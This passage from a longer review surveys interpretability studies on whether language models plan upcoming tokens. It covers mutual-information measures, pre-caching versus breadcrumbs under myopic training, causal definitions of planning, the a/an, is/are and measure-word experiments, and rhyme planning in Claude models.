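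The patch did not remove everything about the fox story, because later tokens could still attend to the rest of the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that if the model had stored "fox" in several places, changing one of them might not have been enough. The result does show that the hidden states the probe read successfully have little effect by themselves on which animal the model writes. Hanna and Ameisen also point out that the words before the animal are not very specific to it. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage, but "small" and "curious" would have suited a rabbit just as well. Even if the model had chosen the fox early, there is no sign that it chose the other words to suit a fox.

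### When the task requires looking ahead

A probe's accuracy depends on how the probe is built and trained as well as on the model. To avoid this, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = Σ P(a, b) × log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

The sum runs over every pair of values that A and B can take. The ratio in square brackets is the one that was 50 for "baby" and "stork". It equals 1 for unrelated values, so its logarithm is zero.

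The same hidden state almost never occurs twice, so the researchers trained a second network to summarise groups of hidden states with codes from a fixed list. They then counted how often the codes occurred together. They compared a code for the model's processing of the prompt with a code for its final hidden state at each later token. If the two codes share a lot of information, the processing of the prompt is closely related to what the model does at that token.

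They trained small models, built like the smallest GPT-3, on several kinds of text. In one task, the model continued sentences from an artificial grammar, where the next few tokens depend mainly on local rules. The shared information fell to about a fifth of its starting value by ten tokens ahead. In another task, each prompt listed the connections in a random network, and the model had to write a route from node 1 to node 2, such as "1 11 8 2". The shared information stayed high along the whole route. On the shorter routes, the model's hidden states for the prompt shared more information with the second intermediate node than with the first. The researchers suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, but they note that the last step may just be less uncertain.

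Each network contained two correct routes and one decoy, so the researchers could test whether the model also represented the correct route it did not write. The model's processing of the prompt shared 7.6 times as much information with this unused route as with the decoy on short routes, and 1.45 times as much on long routes. The model's answers were correct 92% of the time on short routes and 60% of the time on long ones.

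Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say that mutual information does not directly measure planning. It is a form of correlation, and the hidden states for the prompt and for the route could be related because both depend on the same network. The path-finding task does have an advantage over ordinary text. To choose a good first node, the model has to know whether that node leads to the goal, so high accuracy is evidence that it works out something about later nodes before writing the first, regardless of the results from the probes or codes. In the artificial grammar, and probably in much ordinary writing, a model can do well without looking so far ahead.

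Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) studied how this information changes as a response gets longer in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*. They asked two models, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B, to keep guessing the heights of random British adults. Each model wrote 69 sequences of 60 numbers, starting from a different height each time and always choosing the most probable token. The researchers used regression to predict later numbers from earlier hidden states. As in the other studies, the predictions quickly got worse for numbers further ahead.

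But at a fixed distance of eight tokens, which was three numbers ahead, the predictions improved as the sequence went on. The share of variance they explained rose to nearly 0.8 for Llama and close to 1 for Qwen. Yan and colleagues explain this with a Bayesian model:

P(response | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | response) × P(response)

In their view, a model initially represents many possible responses because a prompt written by a person differs from the text the model would write. As the model generates more of its own text, it narrows these to one response and keeps it. Early hidden states would then predict later tokens poorly because the plan changes, even though the model always has one.

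The same rise would occur if the numbers became more regular. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes "0, 2, 4, 6" and so on. A probe could predict a number far ahead in this sequence, even though the model needs only the last number and a rule to continue it. A long list of heights could easily settle into a regular pattern when a model always chooses its most probable token. Predicting each height from the earlier heights alone would show how much the hidden states add. The regressions also used only 69 sequences, with thousands of numbers in each hidden state, which makes a close fit less impressive, although the method penalised complicated solutions.

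A second experiment by Yan and colleagues gives mixed support to their explanation. They showed the models 64 random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution and asked for more. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 after these random examples and 9.4 after examples that Llama had written itself. But in two of the seven conditions, Llama's first number was further from the true average when it continued its own text, and for Qwen the difference between the two kinds of example was never statistically clear. The experiment measured only what the models wrote, so it cannot show whether they had represented later numbers in advance.

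### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

These decoding studies do not explain why hidden states contain information about later tokens. Wu and colleagues used training to test whether a model computes this information specifically for later use (pre-caching) or as a by-product of predicting the next token (breadcrumbs). For example, if a model identifies New York in order to choose "New" after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the information about "York" in its hidden state is a breadcrumb.

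Pre-caching might seem impossible in a model trained only to predict the next token. It can arise because of the way training assigns credit. The model makes a prediction at every position in a text, and each prediction has a loss, which is larger when the correct token had a lower probability. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total. The computation at "breezy" affects the prediction right after "breezy", but it also affects every later prediction through attention. In simplified form, the adjustment follows the gradient:

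gradient = Σᵢ ∇ᵢ ℓᵢ + Σᵢ Σⱼ₍ⱼ﹥ᵢ₎ ∇ᵢ ℓⱼ

Here ℓⱼ is the loss at position j, and ∇ᵢ is the direction in which changing the computation at position i changes a loss fastest. The first sum improves each computation for its own prediction. The second encourages pre-caching by improving each computation for the predictions at later positions.

Wu and colleagues removed the second sum, which they call myopic training. The resulting model can still attend to earlier hidden states, but nothing in its training has made those states useful for later positions. Any benefit it gets from them comes from breadcrumbs. The myopia gap is the difference in loss between the two kinds of training:

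myopia gap = loss after myopic training − loss after ordinary training

A large gap means pre-caching matters for the task. If the gap is near zero, a model can do about as well without it.

To check that the method works, they designed a task that rewards pre-caching. At each position n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. It has to produce:

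yₙ = zₙ × [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) × xₙ

When the switch is 0, the model repeats the current number. When it is 1, the model has to add up the sines for the previous ten numbers. The sum starts with the number before the current one, so the sine for the current number is never necessary at the current position.

The models had two layers. They can solve the task efficiently by computing sin(10xₙ) in the first layer at every position, in case it is needed later, and collecting the previous ten results in the second. Otherwise, the second layer would have to calculate all ten sines at once, which is much harder for a small network. The table shows the loss for each kind of training, divided by p so that the rows are comparable. A model that always output zero would have a scaled loss of 1.26.

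| Probability that the model must add up the sines (p) | Loss after myopic training | Loss after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.096 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.0030 |
| 1.0 | 1.26 | 0.0074 |

Ordinary training nearly solved the task, while myopic training did little or no better than always answering zero. In the top row, where p = 0.01, the chance that none of the next ten positions uses a particular sine is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The ordinarily trained model still learned to compute sines in advance, although it would never use most of them.

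Probes confirmed that the ordinary model computed sin(10xₙ) in its first layer. They are more convincing here than in the language studies because a linear probe can't calculate a sine by itself, and because the inputs are independent random numbers, so the probe can't use a correlation between the current number and the next.

The gap was much smaller for language. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, a gap of 0.12. A version that could see only the current token had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore got about 94% of the ordinary model's benefit from earlier text, although its hidden states had never been trained to help later predictions.

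They also tested whether ordinary training makes a model worse at predicting the next token in order to better predict later ones. They trained another model whose hidden states only had to help predict the next token, because a frozen copy of the ordinary model supplied all the earlier hidden states. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. Ordinary training therefore seems to make GPT-2 only slightly worse at predicting the next token.

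The results for arithmetic fell between those for the sines and those for ordinary language. The same type of model multiplied four-digit by eight-digit numbers with 99% accuracy after ordinary training and 26% after myopic training. Wu and colleagues also padded numbers of up to five digits with zeros, to a length of either five or ten. Padding to ten digits instead of five improved the ordinary model's results, but it cut the myopic model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers from 39% to 5%. The researchers think the ordinary model uses the positions of the zeros for calculations it will need later. Predicting the next padding zero doesn't require these calculations, so myopic training doesn't train the model to do them.

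To test whether model size matters, the researchers ran both kinds of training on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap between the two grew with size. This suggests that larger models do more pre-caching, but the comparison is harder to interpret than the one with GPT-2 because the Pythia models had already been through ordinary training. Myopic training had to undo some effects of that earlier training as well as teach the models without future credit. The passages were also only 64 tokens long, so the experiments could not measure preparation for text further ahead. Current models have far more than 2.8 billion parameters, and these results can't be used to estimate how much pre-caching they do.

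### Causal definitions of planning

Pre-caching is still different from planning. In the sine task, the model prepares for later positions, but it cannot determine the answers in advance because they depend on random inputs that it has yet to receive and cannot influence.

Planning can also occur without pre-caching. Suppose a model represents "kite" after "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to", and this makes it write "fly". The representation helps predict the next token, so even myopic training would encourage it. The small myopia gap in GPT-2 therefore doesn't rule out this kind of planning.

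Hanna and Ameisen define planning as having an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions. The representation must cause the model to write the word at least two tokens later (forward planning), and it must also cause the model to write earlier words that make the later one fit (backward planning).

They illustrate the difference with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and removing this representation may stop it from writing "Austin". That would be forward planning. Backward planning would also require the representation of "Austin" to help produce "is", but the model would write "is" anyway, since it fits whatever the capital is called.

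Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turn a similar idea into a procedure. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state down into a large number of possible features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing. A feature counts as evidence of planning if it meets two criteria:

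- **Future-token encoding:** when the researchers convert the feature's direction into scores for every token in the vocabulary, a token that the model will write later is among the highest.
- **Precursor influence:** when they subtract the feature's direction from an earlier hidden state and let the model continue, the next token changes, at least one token between it and the later token changes, and the later token disappears.

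They call it improvisation if a feature meets the first criterion but affects the output only immediately before the later token. They label a case "can't say" if subtracting the feature produces nonsense, or if the later token already appeared in the prompt, because the model might be copying it.

In one of their examples, Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, was writing Python code to sort a list of pairs by their second element. Python counts from zero, so the code refers to this element as "1". A feature that promoted "1" was already active when the model was about to write the comma that had to come before the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and "1" never appeared, so the comma seems to have depended on the "1" that was going to follow it.

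Both definitions require an early representation that causes the later word and affects the words before it, so a successful probe is not enough to satisfy either. Both also exclude the Austin example, in which the next token would stay the same. Ma and Rui also distinguish information that a probe can read from information that changes the output when researchers replace it. Their stricter test corresponds roughly to forward planning, since it does not check whether the earlier words were chosen to suit the later one.

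The definitions classify some changes differently. Suppose researchers suppress "kite" at "to", and the model writes "fly a drone" instead of "fly a kite". Hanna and Ameisen would call the original representation of "kite" forward planning. Nainani and colleagues would not call it planning, but they would not call it improvisation either, because it had an effect well before "kite". If the model instead writes "buy a drone", the suppression has changed "fly" but not "a". Nainani and colleagues would still not count this as planning, but Hanna and Ameisen could if "kite" had caused the model to choose "fly".

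Nainani and colleagues also require only that the earlier words change. Suppressing an important feature might make the model write something else, such as "feed the ducks", even if it had not chosen "fly a" to suit "kite". Hanna and Ameisen require the earlier words to suit the later one, which is closer to what people usually mean by planning but harder to measure. Researchers could test this by adding a representation of "boat" and checking whether the model writes "sail a boat".

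Their definition is broader in what a model can plan, since it allows for a representation of a concept, such as "something to fly on a string". Nainani and colleagues look for features that promote a specific token, so they could miss a plan that the model has not yet tied to a particular word. This may matter because people often seem to anticipate a kind of thing before they anticipate a word for it.

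The definitions also differ on distance. Taken literally, precursor influence requires at least one token between the next token and the planned one. This excludes the case where a model writes "an" because it is about to write "accountant", however clear the causal evidence, because nothing comes between the two words. Hanna and Ameisen's definition includes this case.

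## The choice between "a" and "an" in language models

A language model that writes "an accountant" has to produce "an" before "accountant". If it chooses "an" because it is going to write "accountant", it is planning one word ahead. Psycholinguists have used the same two articles to test whether readers predict upcoming words, with uncertain results. Models are easier to study in that they choose the article themselves, and researchers can change their hidden states to see whether the article changes too.

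### Two routes to the right article

A correct article is weak evidence of planning by itself. Suppose a model has just written "fly" in the kite sentence and will continue with an article and one of four nouns: "kite" (probability 0.70), "toy" (0.10), "airplane" (0.15) or "umbrella" (0.05). The probability of "an" is the sum for the nouns that begin with a vowel sound:

P(an) = P(airplane) + P(umbrella) = 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20

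A model could reach 0.20 this way, by representing the likely nouns and their first sounds. It could also have learned a direct link from the context to the article, because "an" came next in about a fifth of similar sentences in its training text. In that case, the nouns matter only once the article is there. After "an", the model gives "airplane" a probability of 0.75, so the probability of "an airplane" is again 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15. Both methods give every phrase the same probability, so nobody could tell which one the model uses from this sentence's probabilities alone.

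The two mechanisms would give different results if a researcher suppressed a noun inside the model. If the model chooses the article through the nouns, suppressing "airplane" would leave the other three nouns with a total probability of 0.85, and "an" would fall from 0.20 to 0.05 / 0.85, or about 0.06. Suppressing "kite" instead would raise "an" to 0.20 / 0.30, or about 0.67. If the model uses a direct link, "an" would stay at 0.20 in both cases.

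Direct links of this general kind do seem to exist. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) searched GPT-2 and Pythia models for neurons that promote one particular token, then for the attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) that activate those neurons. One head activated a neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". The head responds to a type of phrase, and the neuron supplies the function word, apparently without any information about what follows it. Neo and colleagues also mention an earlier discovery of a neuron specialised for "an". Either a noun or a context could activate such a neuron, so it is compatible with both routes.

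### Accountants and financial records

Hanna and Ameisen gave models descriptions that point to a single noun. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant". They used 108 descriptions of professions and 350 of concrete nouns. Claude wrote the descriptions, and the researchers checked them and rewrote the vague ones. They preceded each description with one completed example, such as "Someone who heals sick pets is a veterinarian", because without it the models often continued with something other than an article.

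Of the 458 nouns, 353 need "a" and 105 need "an", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time without using the noun. Hanna and Ameisen therefore report recall for each article, which is the share of the nouns needing that article for which the model predicted it. Always writing "a" gives a recall of 1 for "a" and 0 for "an". If a model guessed at random, its two expected recalls would also add up to 1, however often it chose "an". For example, a model that wrote "an" for a random 30% of the nouns would have an expected recall of 0.3 for "an" and 0.7 for "a".

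This makes "an" the control for word frequency. All the models were from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family and had recall above 0.8 for "a". The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, achieved this by always predicting "a". Recall for "an" rose through the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and passed 0.8 at 14 billion. The 14-billion model's recall scores for "a" and "an" therefore add up to more than 1.6, far more than a preference for either article could produce.

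The completed example may have made "an" harder to produce. The researchers drew it at random from the same items, so it contained "a" about three times in four, and a small model may have partly copied that. But failure to find the noun can't fully explain the smaller models' difficulty. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, models above 4 billion parameters produced the expected noun more than 80% of the time, and the smaller ones did moderately well. A small model can apparently work out "accountant" and still write "a" before it, perhaps because it works out the noun too late.

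When given the wrong article, the best models still wrote the expected noun 30 to 40% of the time, producing phrases like "a accountant". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that these models had planned for the noun so strongly that they wrote it despite the article. This is possible, but the description was still in the prompt, so the models could have worked out the noun from it after receiving the article.

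### Suppressing and amplifying the noun

To look for nouns inside the models, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, which are similar to the sparse autoencoders that Nainani and colleagues used. A transcoder uses the same kind of features to imitate one of the model's feed-forward blocks. With transcoders, they could trace how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output.

In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is". They strengthened features that promote "an", which raised the probability of "an". The accountant features seemed to be the model's ordinary representation of the word, not one used only for planning.

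The researchers then searched for such features automatically in every item. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at "is" and either promoted the expected noun (or its beginning) or had the noun in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. They ran two interventions:

- Where a model had chosen the right article, they set its planning features to zero.
- Where it had chosen the wrong one, they multiplied the features by five.

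Setting the features to zero lowered the probability of the correct article, and multiplying them raised it substantially, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. But both effects were almost entirely limited to nouns that need "an" rather than "a".

This asymmetry makes sense if "a" is the default. If a model loses "therapist", the other candidates mostly need "a" as well, and a model with no candidate would still predict "a". The noun has to overcome this general preference only when the correct article is "an", so those items provide nearly all the evidence. Tracing the features also showed that more of the influence on the output passed through the planning features when models correctly predicted "an" than when they got it wrong. The share was small even when they were correct, probably because much of the computation establishes that some article is needed.

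Any large disturbance might change a model's output, so as a baseline the researchers also intervened on the same number of randomly chosen active features. Setting these to zero occasionally did some harm, but multiplying them didn't improve the choice of article. The effect therefore depends on which features the researchers change.

The accountant features might also raise "an" directly, just because they happen to point partly in the same direction as the model's output for "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while holding all the other features at their original values, which blocked any indirect effect through those features. The remaining effects were much weaker, and amplifying the planning features now hurt as often as it helped. Most of the original effect must therefore pass through other features, probably including those that promote "a" or "an".

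They also amplified the planning features while the models continued unrelated children's stories. The models often wrote the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. This is further evidence that the noun features don't promote articles by themselves. The features seem to influence which article the model uses when the sentence already calls for one.

The random features used as a baseline have nothing to do with accountants, so they don't control for association with the topic. A feature for the topic of accounting could easily meet the researchers' criteria, because texts about accounting often contain the word "accountant". The phrase "financial records" might activate that feature, and the model might have learned that "an" tends to follow in such contexts. Suppressing the feature would then reduce "an" even if the model had not yet selected a noun.

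"Bookkeeper" would be a useful comparison because it fits the description nearly as well as "accountant" and belongs to the same subject, but needs "a". If replacing the accountant features with bookkeeper features changed "an" to "a", their shared subject could not explain the change.

Hanna and Ameisen looked at why the middle-sized models often fail. When the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters wrongly wrote "a", they had far fewer active planning features than when they correctly wrote "an". The largest model they examined had many in both cases, and the two smallest had few in either. So the middle-sized models seem to have the necessary connections but often fail to activate the noun in time.

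### Verbs, Spanish articles and Chinese measure words

In two other tasks, a short word also has to agree with what comes next. In one, the model completes a subtraction such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" and should write "is" before 1 and "are" before any other number. In the other, it answers a description in Spanish with a noun and its article, "el" or "la".

| Task | Example of a correct ending | Number of items | Recall of the less common form |
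|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | "an accountant" | 458 | Zero in the two smallest models, above 0.8 at 14 billion parameters |
| is/are | "is 1" | 360 | Poor up to 4 billion parameters, perfect from 8 billion |
| el/la | "el pulpo" (the octopus) | 411 | Never above 0.6 for "la" |

The verb task gives the clearest sign that small models can get the number right and still choose the wrong verb form. When the researchers supplied the verb, even the smallest models gave the right number, whether or not the verb agreed with it. When the models had to choose the verb, they wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". Suppressing and amplifying the planning features again affected mainly the less common form, "is". Blocking the indirect effects again weakened the result, though less than it had with "a" and "an".

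The word "is" is less common within this test, but it is a very common verb in ordinary English, so small models probably chose "are" because the prompt had just mentioned several dogs. The verb task therefore controls more for copying the plural from the context than for the general frequency of the word.

The Spanish results were much weaker. No model was perfect even on "el", the more common article, and intervening on the planning features had little effect. The models had few such features, and some of them responded to the English word for the noun, which has no grammatical gender. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen-3 is not good enough at Spanish. They may well be right, but the failure is unfortunate, because a Spanish article agrees with its noun even when an adjective comes between them, whereas the choice between "a" and "an" depends only on the next word.

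In Chinese, which Qwen-3 handles well, a number needs a measure word before the noun, much like "head" in "four head of cattle". Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences that led to different measure words. They suppressed the features for one sentence's noun and inserted those for another's, for example replacing "bird" with "painting". The measure word changed to match the inserted noun in about 20% of cases in the smallest model they tested and 52% in the largest.

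Replacing one noun with another is more informative than suppressing a noun, because the researchers can predict what the new word should be. But the experiment used only ten sentences, and some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns. This similarity may account for some of the effect, because inserting the noun's features while blocking the indirect effects still worked about half as often as the full intervention.

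### "An accountant" as a single unit

A model may store "an accountant" as one item, much as English speakers may store "of course". It would then write "an" because the item begins with it, without separately choosing an article to suit the noun.

The idea is plausible because models combine tokens into larger units. Llama-2 7B receives the word "northeastern" as the four tokens "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports that information about the separate tokens quickly becomes hard to read from the hidden state at the last token, as if the model had replaced the pieces with the word. The same happens with names such as "Eiffel Tower". *From Tokens to Words* (2024) further reports that models form a single representation of a word with several tokens and can write out the original tokens from it. If a model stores "an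 accountant" like this, writing "an" is the first step in writing out a single unit, like writing the "n" of "northeastern", rather than preparation for "accountant".

Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also pass the verb test, and that "is 1", in "there is 1 dog left", is a much less plausible stored unit. This is a reasonable answer for verbs. It also weakens the objection for articles, because planning would explain both tasks, but a model could still use stored phrases for common nouns and something else for numbers. Hanna and Ameisen themselves think that models learn planning piecemeal, with different mechanisms for different tasks, so success with verbs doesn't show how a model chooses articles.

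Kim and Lee (2026) provide more direct evidence in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*. They adapted a classic test in which children who have never heard the word "wug" correctly say "two wugs", which shows that they have not just memorised the plural. Kim and Lee first trained a classifier to predict from a token's embedding whether the token follows "a" or "an". They trained it only on words whose spelling agrees with their sound, such as "banana" and "apple", and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". It classified 41 of 41 correctly in a Llama model, 39 of 41 in a Qwen model and 49 of 50 in a Gemma model. The direction it found in the embeddings therefore reflects sound and not just the first letter.

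They then invented tokens that differed only along this direction and asked the models to translate "I saw a ___" from Chinese, with an invented token as the noun. The models favoured "a" near one end of the direction and, less strongly, "an" near the other. They couldn't have memorised "an" with a word that had never existed, so this answers the objection that every article comes from a stored phrase. But the invented noun was already in the Chinese sentence, so the experiment doesn't show that a model anticipates a noun it hasn't seen.

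Kim and Lee used sentences from Wikipedia to train a linear map that predicts, from the hidden state just before the article, the word the model would write after the article. In the last layers, the right word was among the map's top five about 90% of the time. They also used the map in reverse to find the direction in this hidden state that corresponds to that word starting with a vowel sound. Pushing the state along that direction changed the article in 84 to 90% of cases at the best layer. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the figure was 86%.

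Kim and Lee conclude that models predict the word after the article and use its sound to choose between "a" and "an". The high accuracy suggests that the hidden state contains information about particular words. However, Kim and Lee kept only examples in which the model's top prediction was right for both the article and the word after it, so the text was unusually predictable.

The steering result is harder to interpret. A word that follows "an" nearly always begins with a vowel sound, so the map could learn to predict vowels from a hidden state that already encodes the choice of "an". The direction for "vowel sound next" might then be nearly the same as the direction for "write 'an'", and pushing along it would change the article even if the model did not use a forecast of the following word to choose it. The steering worked only in late layers, where the model may already have largely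 chosen the article. Kim and Lee acknowledge that they have not identified the exact computation.

### Steering from the question

Intervening earlier would avoid some of this difficulty. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) steered models as the models processed a question, then checked whether the answer used "a" or "an". They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families.

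They paired nouns of the same kind that need different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale" or "eye" and "heart". For each noun they had 13 questions that strongly suggested it, from which they calculated the steering direction, and five more for testing. Each prompt began with two answered questions, one with the answer "a bicycle" and the other with "an airplane", so that neither article had an advantage. To steer from "elephant" to "whale", they added this to one hidden state near the end of the question:

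1.5 × (average state for whale questions − average state for elephant questions)

Steering made the target noun more common in the answers. In all 23 models, it also shifted the article before the noun towards the one the target takes. For example, steering a question about elephants towards "whale" produced more "a" and less "an". When a question strongly suggested the original noun, the target still appeared much less often than it did in answers to questions about the target itself. Steering worked better on neutral questions that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?"

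Maar and colleagues interpret the shift as backward planning, because the model adapts the article to a noun it has not yet written. The experiment complements Hanna and Ameisen's well because it replaces one noun with another of the same kind and covers far more models. But the two sets of questions call for different articles as well as different nouns, so the steering direction may contain a preference for "a" that is independent of the noun "whale". Once the model has written "a", it is also less likely to continue with "elephant", so the change of article could cause the change of noun. Steering from "elephant" to "owl" would help to separate the two effects, because both nouns need "an" and only the noun should change.

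A smaller experiment with verbs addresses the problem more directly. Maar and colleagues asked Gemma3 27B questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" and began the answer with "Now there". They steered between questions with the answer 1 and questions with the answer 3. If steering changes only the verb, and the number then follows from the verb, giving the model "is" should have the same effect. When they gave it "is", the model never answered 1. Yet steering the keys question towards 1 produced "is" in 93% of answers and "1" in 58%. The steering must therefore have carried information about the number as well as the verb.

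On average, steering from 3 to 1 changed the verb in only 9.4% of cases and the number in 9.0%. There seem to have been only ten test questions for each answer, so the keys question alone could account for nearly all of the change in the verb. Steering from 1 to 3 changed "is" to "are" in 52.8% of cases but never changed the answer to 3, which looks more like a direct effect on the verb. Maar and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, which seems fair.

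The control also depends on the model. Hanna and Ameisen found that the two largest Qwen-3 models tended to answer 1 when given "is" in place of "are", even when the subtraction gave another number. In such models, changing the verb is enough to change the number, so a researcher would need to keep the verb fixed while steering to learn whether the model represents the number separately from the verb.

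### One word ahead

In all these tasks, the word that must agree comes directly before the word it must agree with. Hanna and Ameisen changed features at "is", two tokens before "accountant", the shortest distance their definition of planning allows. Kim and Lee's forecast also covers only the word after the article.

Maar and colleagues apply their steering earlier in the text. After the question mark, the prompt continues with a new line and "Answer:" before the model writes anything, so information from the question has to influence an article several tokens later. This is a longer distance for forward planning, but the prompt supplied the tokens in between, and the only word the model could adapt to the noun was still the article next to it.

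Using longer noun phrases in the English test would not show whether models plan further ahead, because the article in "an experienced accountant" depends only on the adjective. Gender agreement could test planning over a longer distance, but the Qwen-3 models did badly on that task.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on models to look further ahead. The training text supplies the correct article even when the model would have chosen the wrong one, so the model never has to continue from its own "a" when it needed "an". They expect more pressure to plan in models that learn by reinforcement from their own output, because those models have to continue from their earlier choices.

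Their comparison of Qwen-3 models before and after training to follow instructions is inconclusive because the instruction-trained models did better with verbs but slightly worse with "an". In Maar and colleagues' experiment, instruction-trained models responded more strongly to steering on neutral questions, but the pattern was unclear on questions that strongly suggested one noun.

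## Rhyming couplets and planning across a line

To write "an accountant", a model has to plan only one word ahead. Rhyming couplets can test planning over a longer distance. The first line of a couplet fixes the sound that the second line must end on, but the model has to write several other words before it reaches the rhyme. In the couplets Ma and Rui studied, the second rhyme came an average of eight tokens after the line break.

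Several of the experiments use a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A good rhyme doesn't show that the model planned it. The model may have chosen "rabbit" before it started the second line and then written "like a starving" to lead up to it. Or it may have written "His hunger was like a starving" because those words suited the story, and looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end. It could do this because the hidden states at "grab it" stay available to attention throughout the second line.

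### How a line can suit its rhyme without a plan

The words before the rhyme can also be misleading evidence of planning. *Anticipation in LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a poem that GPT-3 wrote about an angry turtle. One line ends in "true", and the next is "If you take the time, he'll be friends with you". Most words that rhyme with "true", such as "hue" or "stew", would sound odd after "with", and the line already uses "you" near the start. It therefore looks as if GPT-3 had planned to end the line with "you".

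The post's alternative explanation is that a model can learn which words are likely after "true" without ever selecting "you" as the rhyme. In poems, a line that follows one ending in "true" often ends in "you", so it also tends to contain words that come before "you", such as "with". A model might learn to expect these words even from poems in which someone had deleted the second word of every rhyming pair.

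Suppose that half of the lines after "true" end in "you", and that "with" is the second-last word in 20% of those lines but in only 2% of the others. The share of lines after "true" that have "with" in that place is

0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.11

A model can learn this 11% directly from the word "true". Once it has written "with", the chance that the line ends in "you" rises from 50% to 0.10 / 0.11, or about 91%. The finished line will look as if the model wrote it to end in "you", even though "you" played no part in the choice of "with".

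Suppressing "you" inside the model, while leaving "true" alone, would distinguish planning from this correlated-line account. The 11% should fall to about 2% if the model chose "with" because of "you", but stay the same if the model learned a link from "true" to "with". Changing "true" to "night" would be much less informative, because both accounts predict a different next line.

The post reports finding no clear signs of anticipation in GPT-3 and GPT-4. In the turtle poem, for example, "shell" suits the subject better than its rhyme, "tell". This would be odd if the model had chosen the two words as a pair, but not if it had written "shell" first and chosen "tell" at the line break to rhyme with it. The post also acknowledges that planning ahead could be especially useful in poetry, because the need to rhyme rules out so many words. A model that plans its couplets might therefore not plan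 ordinary prose.

### "Rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic suppressed the rhyme word inside Claude 3.5 Haiku without changing the first line. They found the word using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. It resembles the transcoders from the article experiments, except that one feature can contribute to many later layers.

They worked backwards from "rabbit" and found that features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The end of "grab it" activated features for the rhyming sound, which activated features for the two candidate words.

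When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, which makes sense because "like a starving" would lead poorly into "habit". The "rabbit" features had also strengthened features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable. If the model had written "like" only because such words often follow lines like the first one, as the correlated-line account holds, suppressing "rabbit" should have made no difference.

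The researchers then added features for "rabbit" and "green" to a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. After a line about the moon that ended in "light", adding "green" led to a line about a meadow's "verdant green". Ordinary poetry wouldn't lead a model to expect "green" after "light", so learned links between neighbouring lines can't explain this result either.

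In the carrot couplet, the researchers also suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added "green" at each token in turn. The ending changed only when they did this at the line break.

For the carrot couplet, this is strong evidence of both forward and backward planning. One possible confound is that "carrot" might activate "rabbit" by association in any kind of text. But "habit" has no such association with carrots, so the rhyme must have activated at least that word.

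It is less clear how often the model plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. The 70% figure covers only the last word of each line, so it doesn't measure how well the other words led up to it. Maar and colleagues add that the evidence is a few persuasive examples from one closed model, which outside researchers can't examine.

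Anthropic has since studied a couplet in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that describes a hidden state in ordinary language. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, reports that these descriptions showed the model planning to end its line with "rabbit". According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of the line break, converted both versions back into hidden states, and steered the model with the difference. The line then ended in "mouse" about half the time.

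The same paper suggests a more cautious reading of another experiment with this method. The difference between the two hidden states carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond to it much as it would to a statement in the prompt. This could also apply to "mouse". Adding a word shows that the model can write towards an inserted target, but removing one, as Lindsey and colleagues did with "rabbit", is better evidence that the model was already using its own.

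### Steering from one rhyme to another

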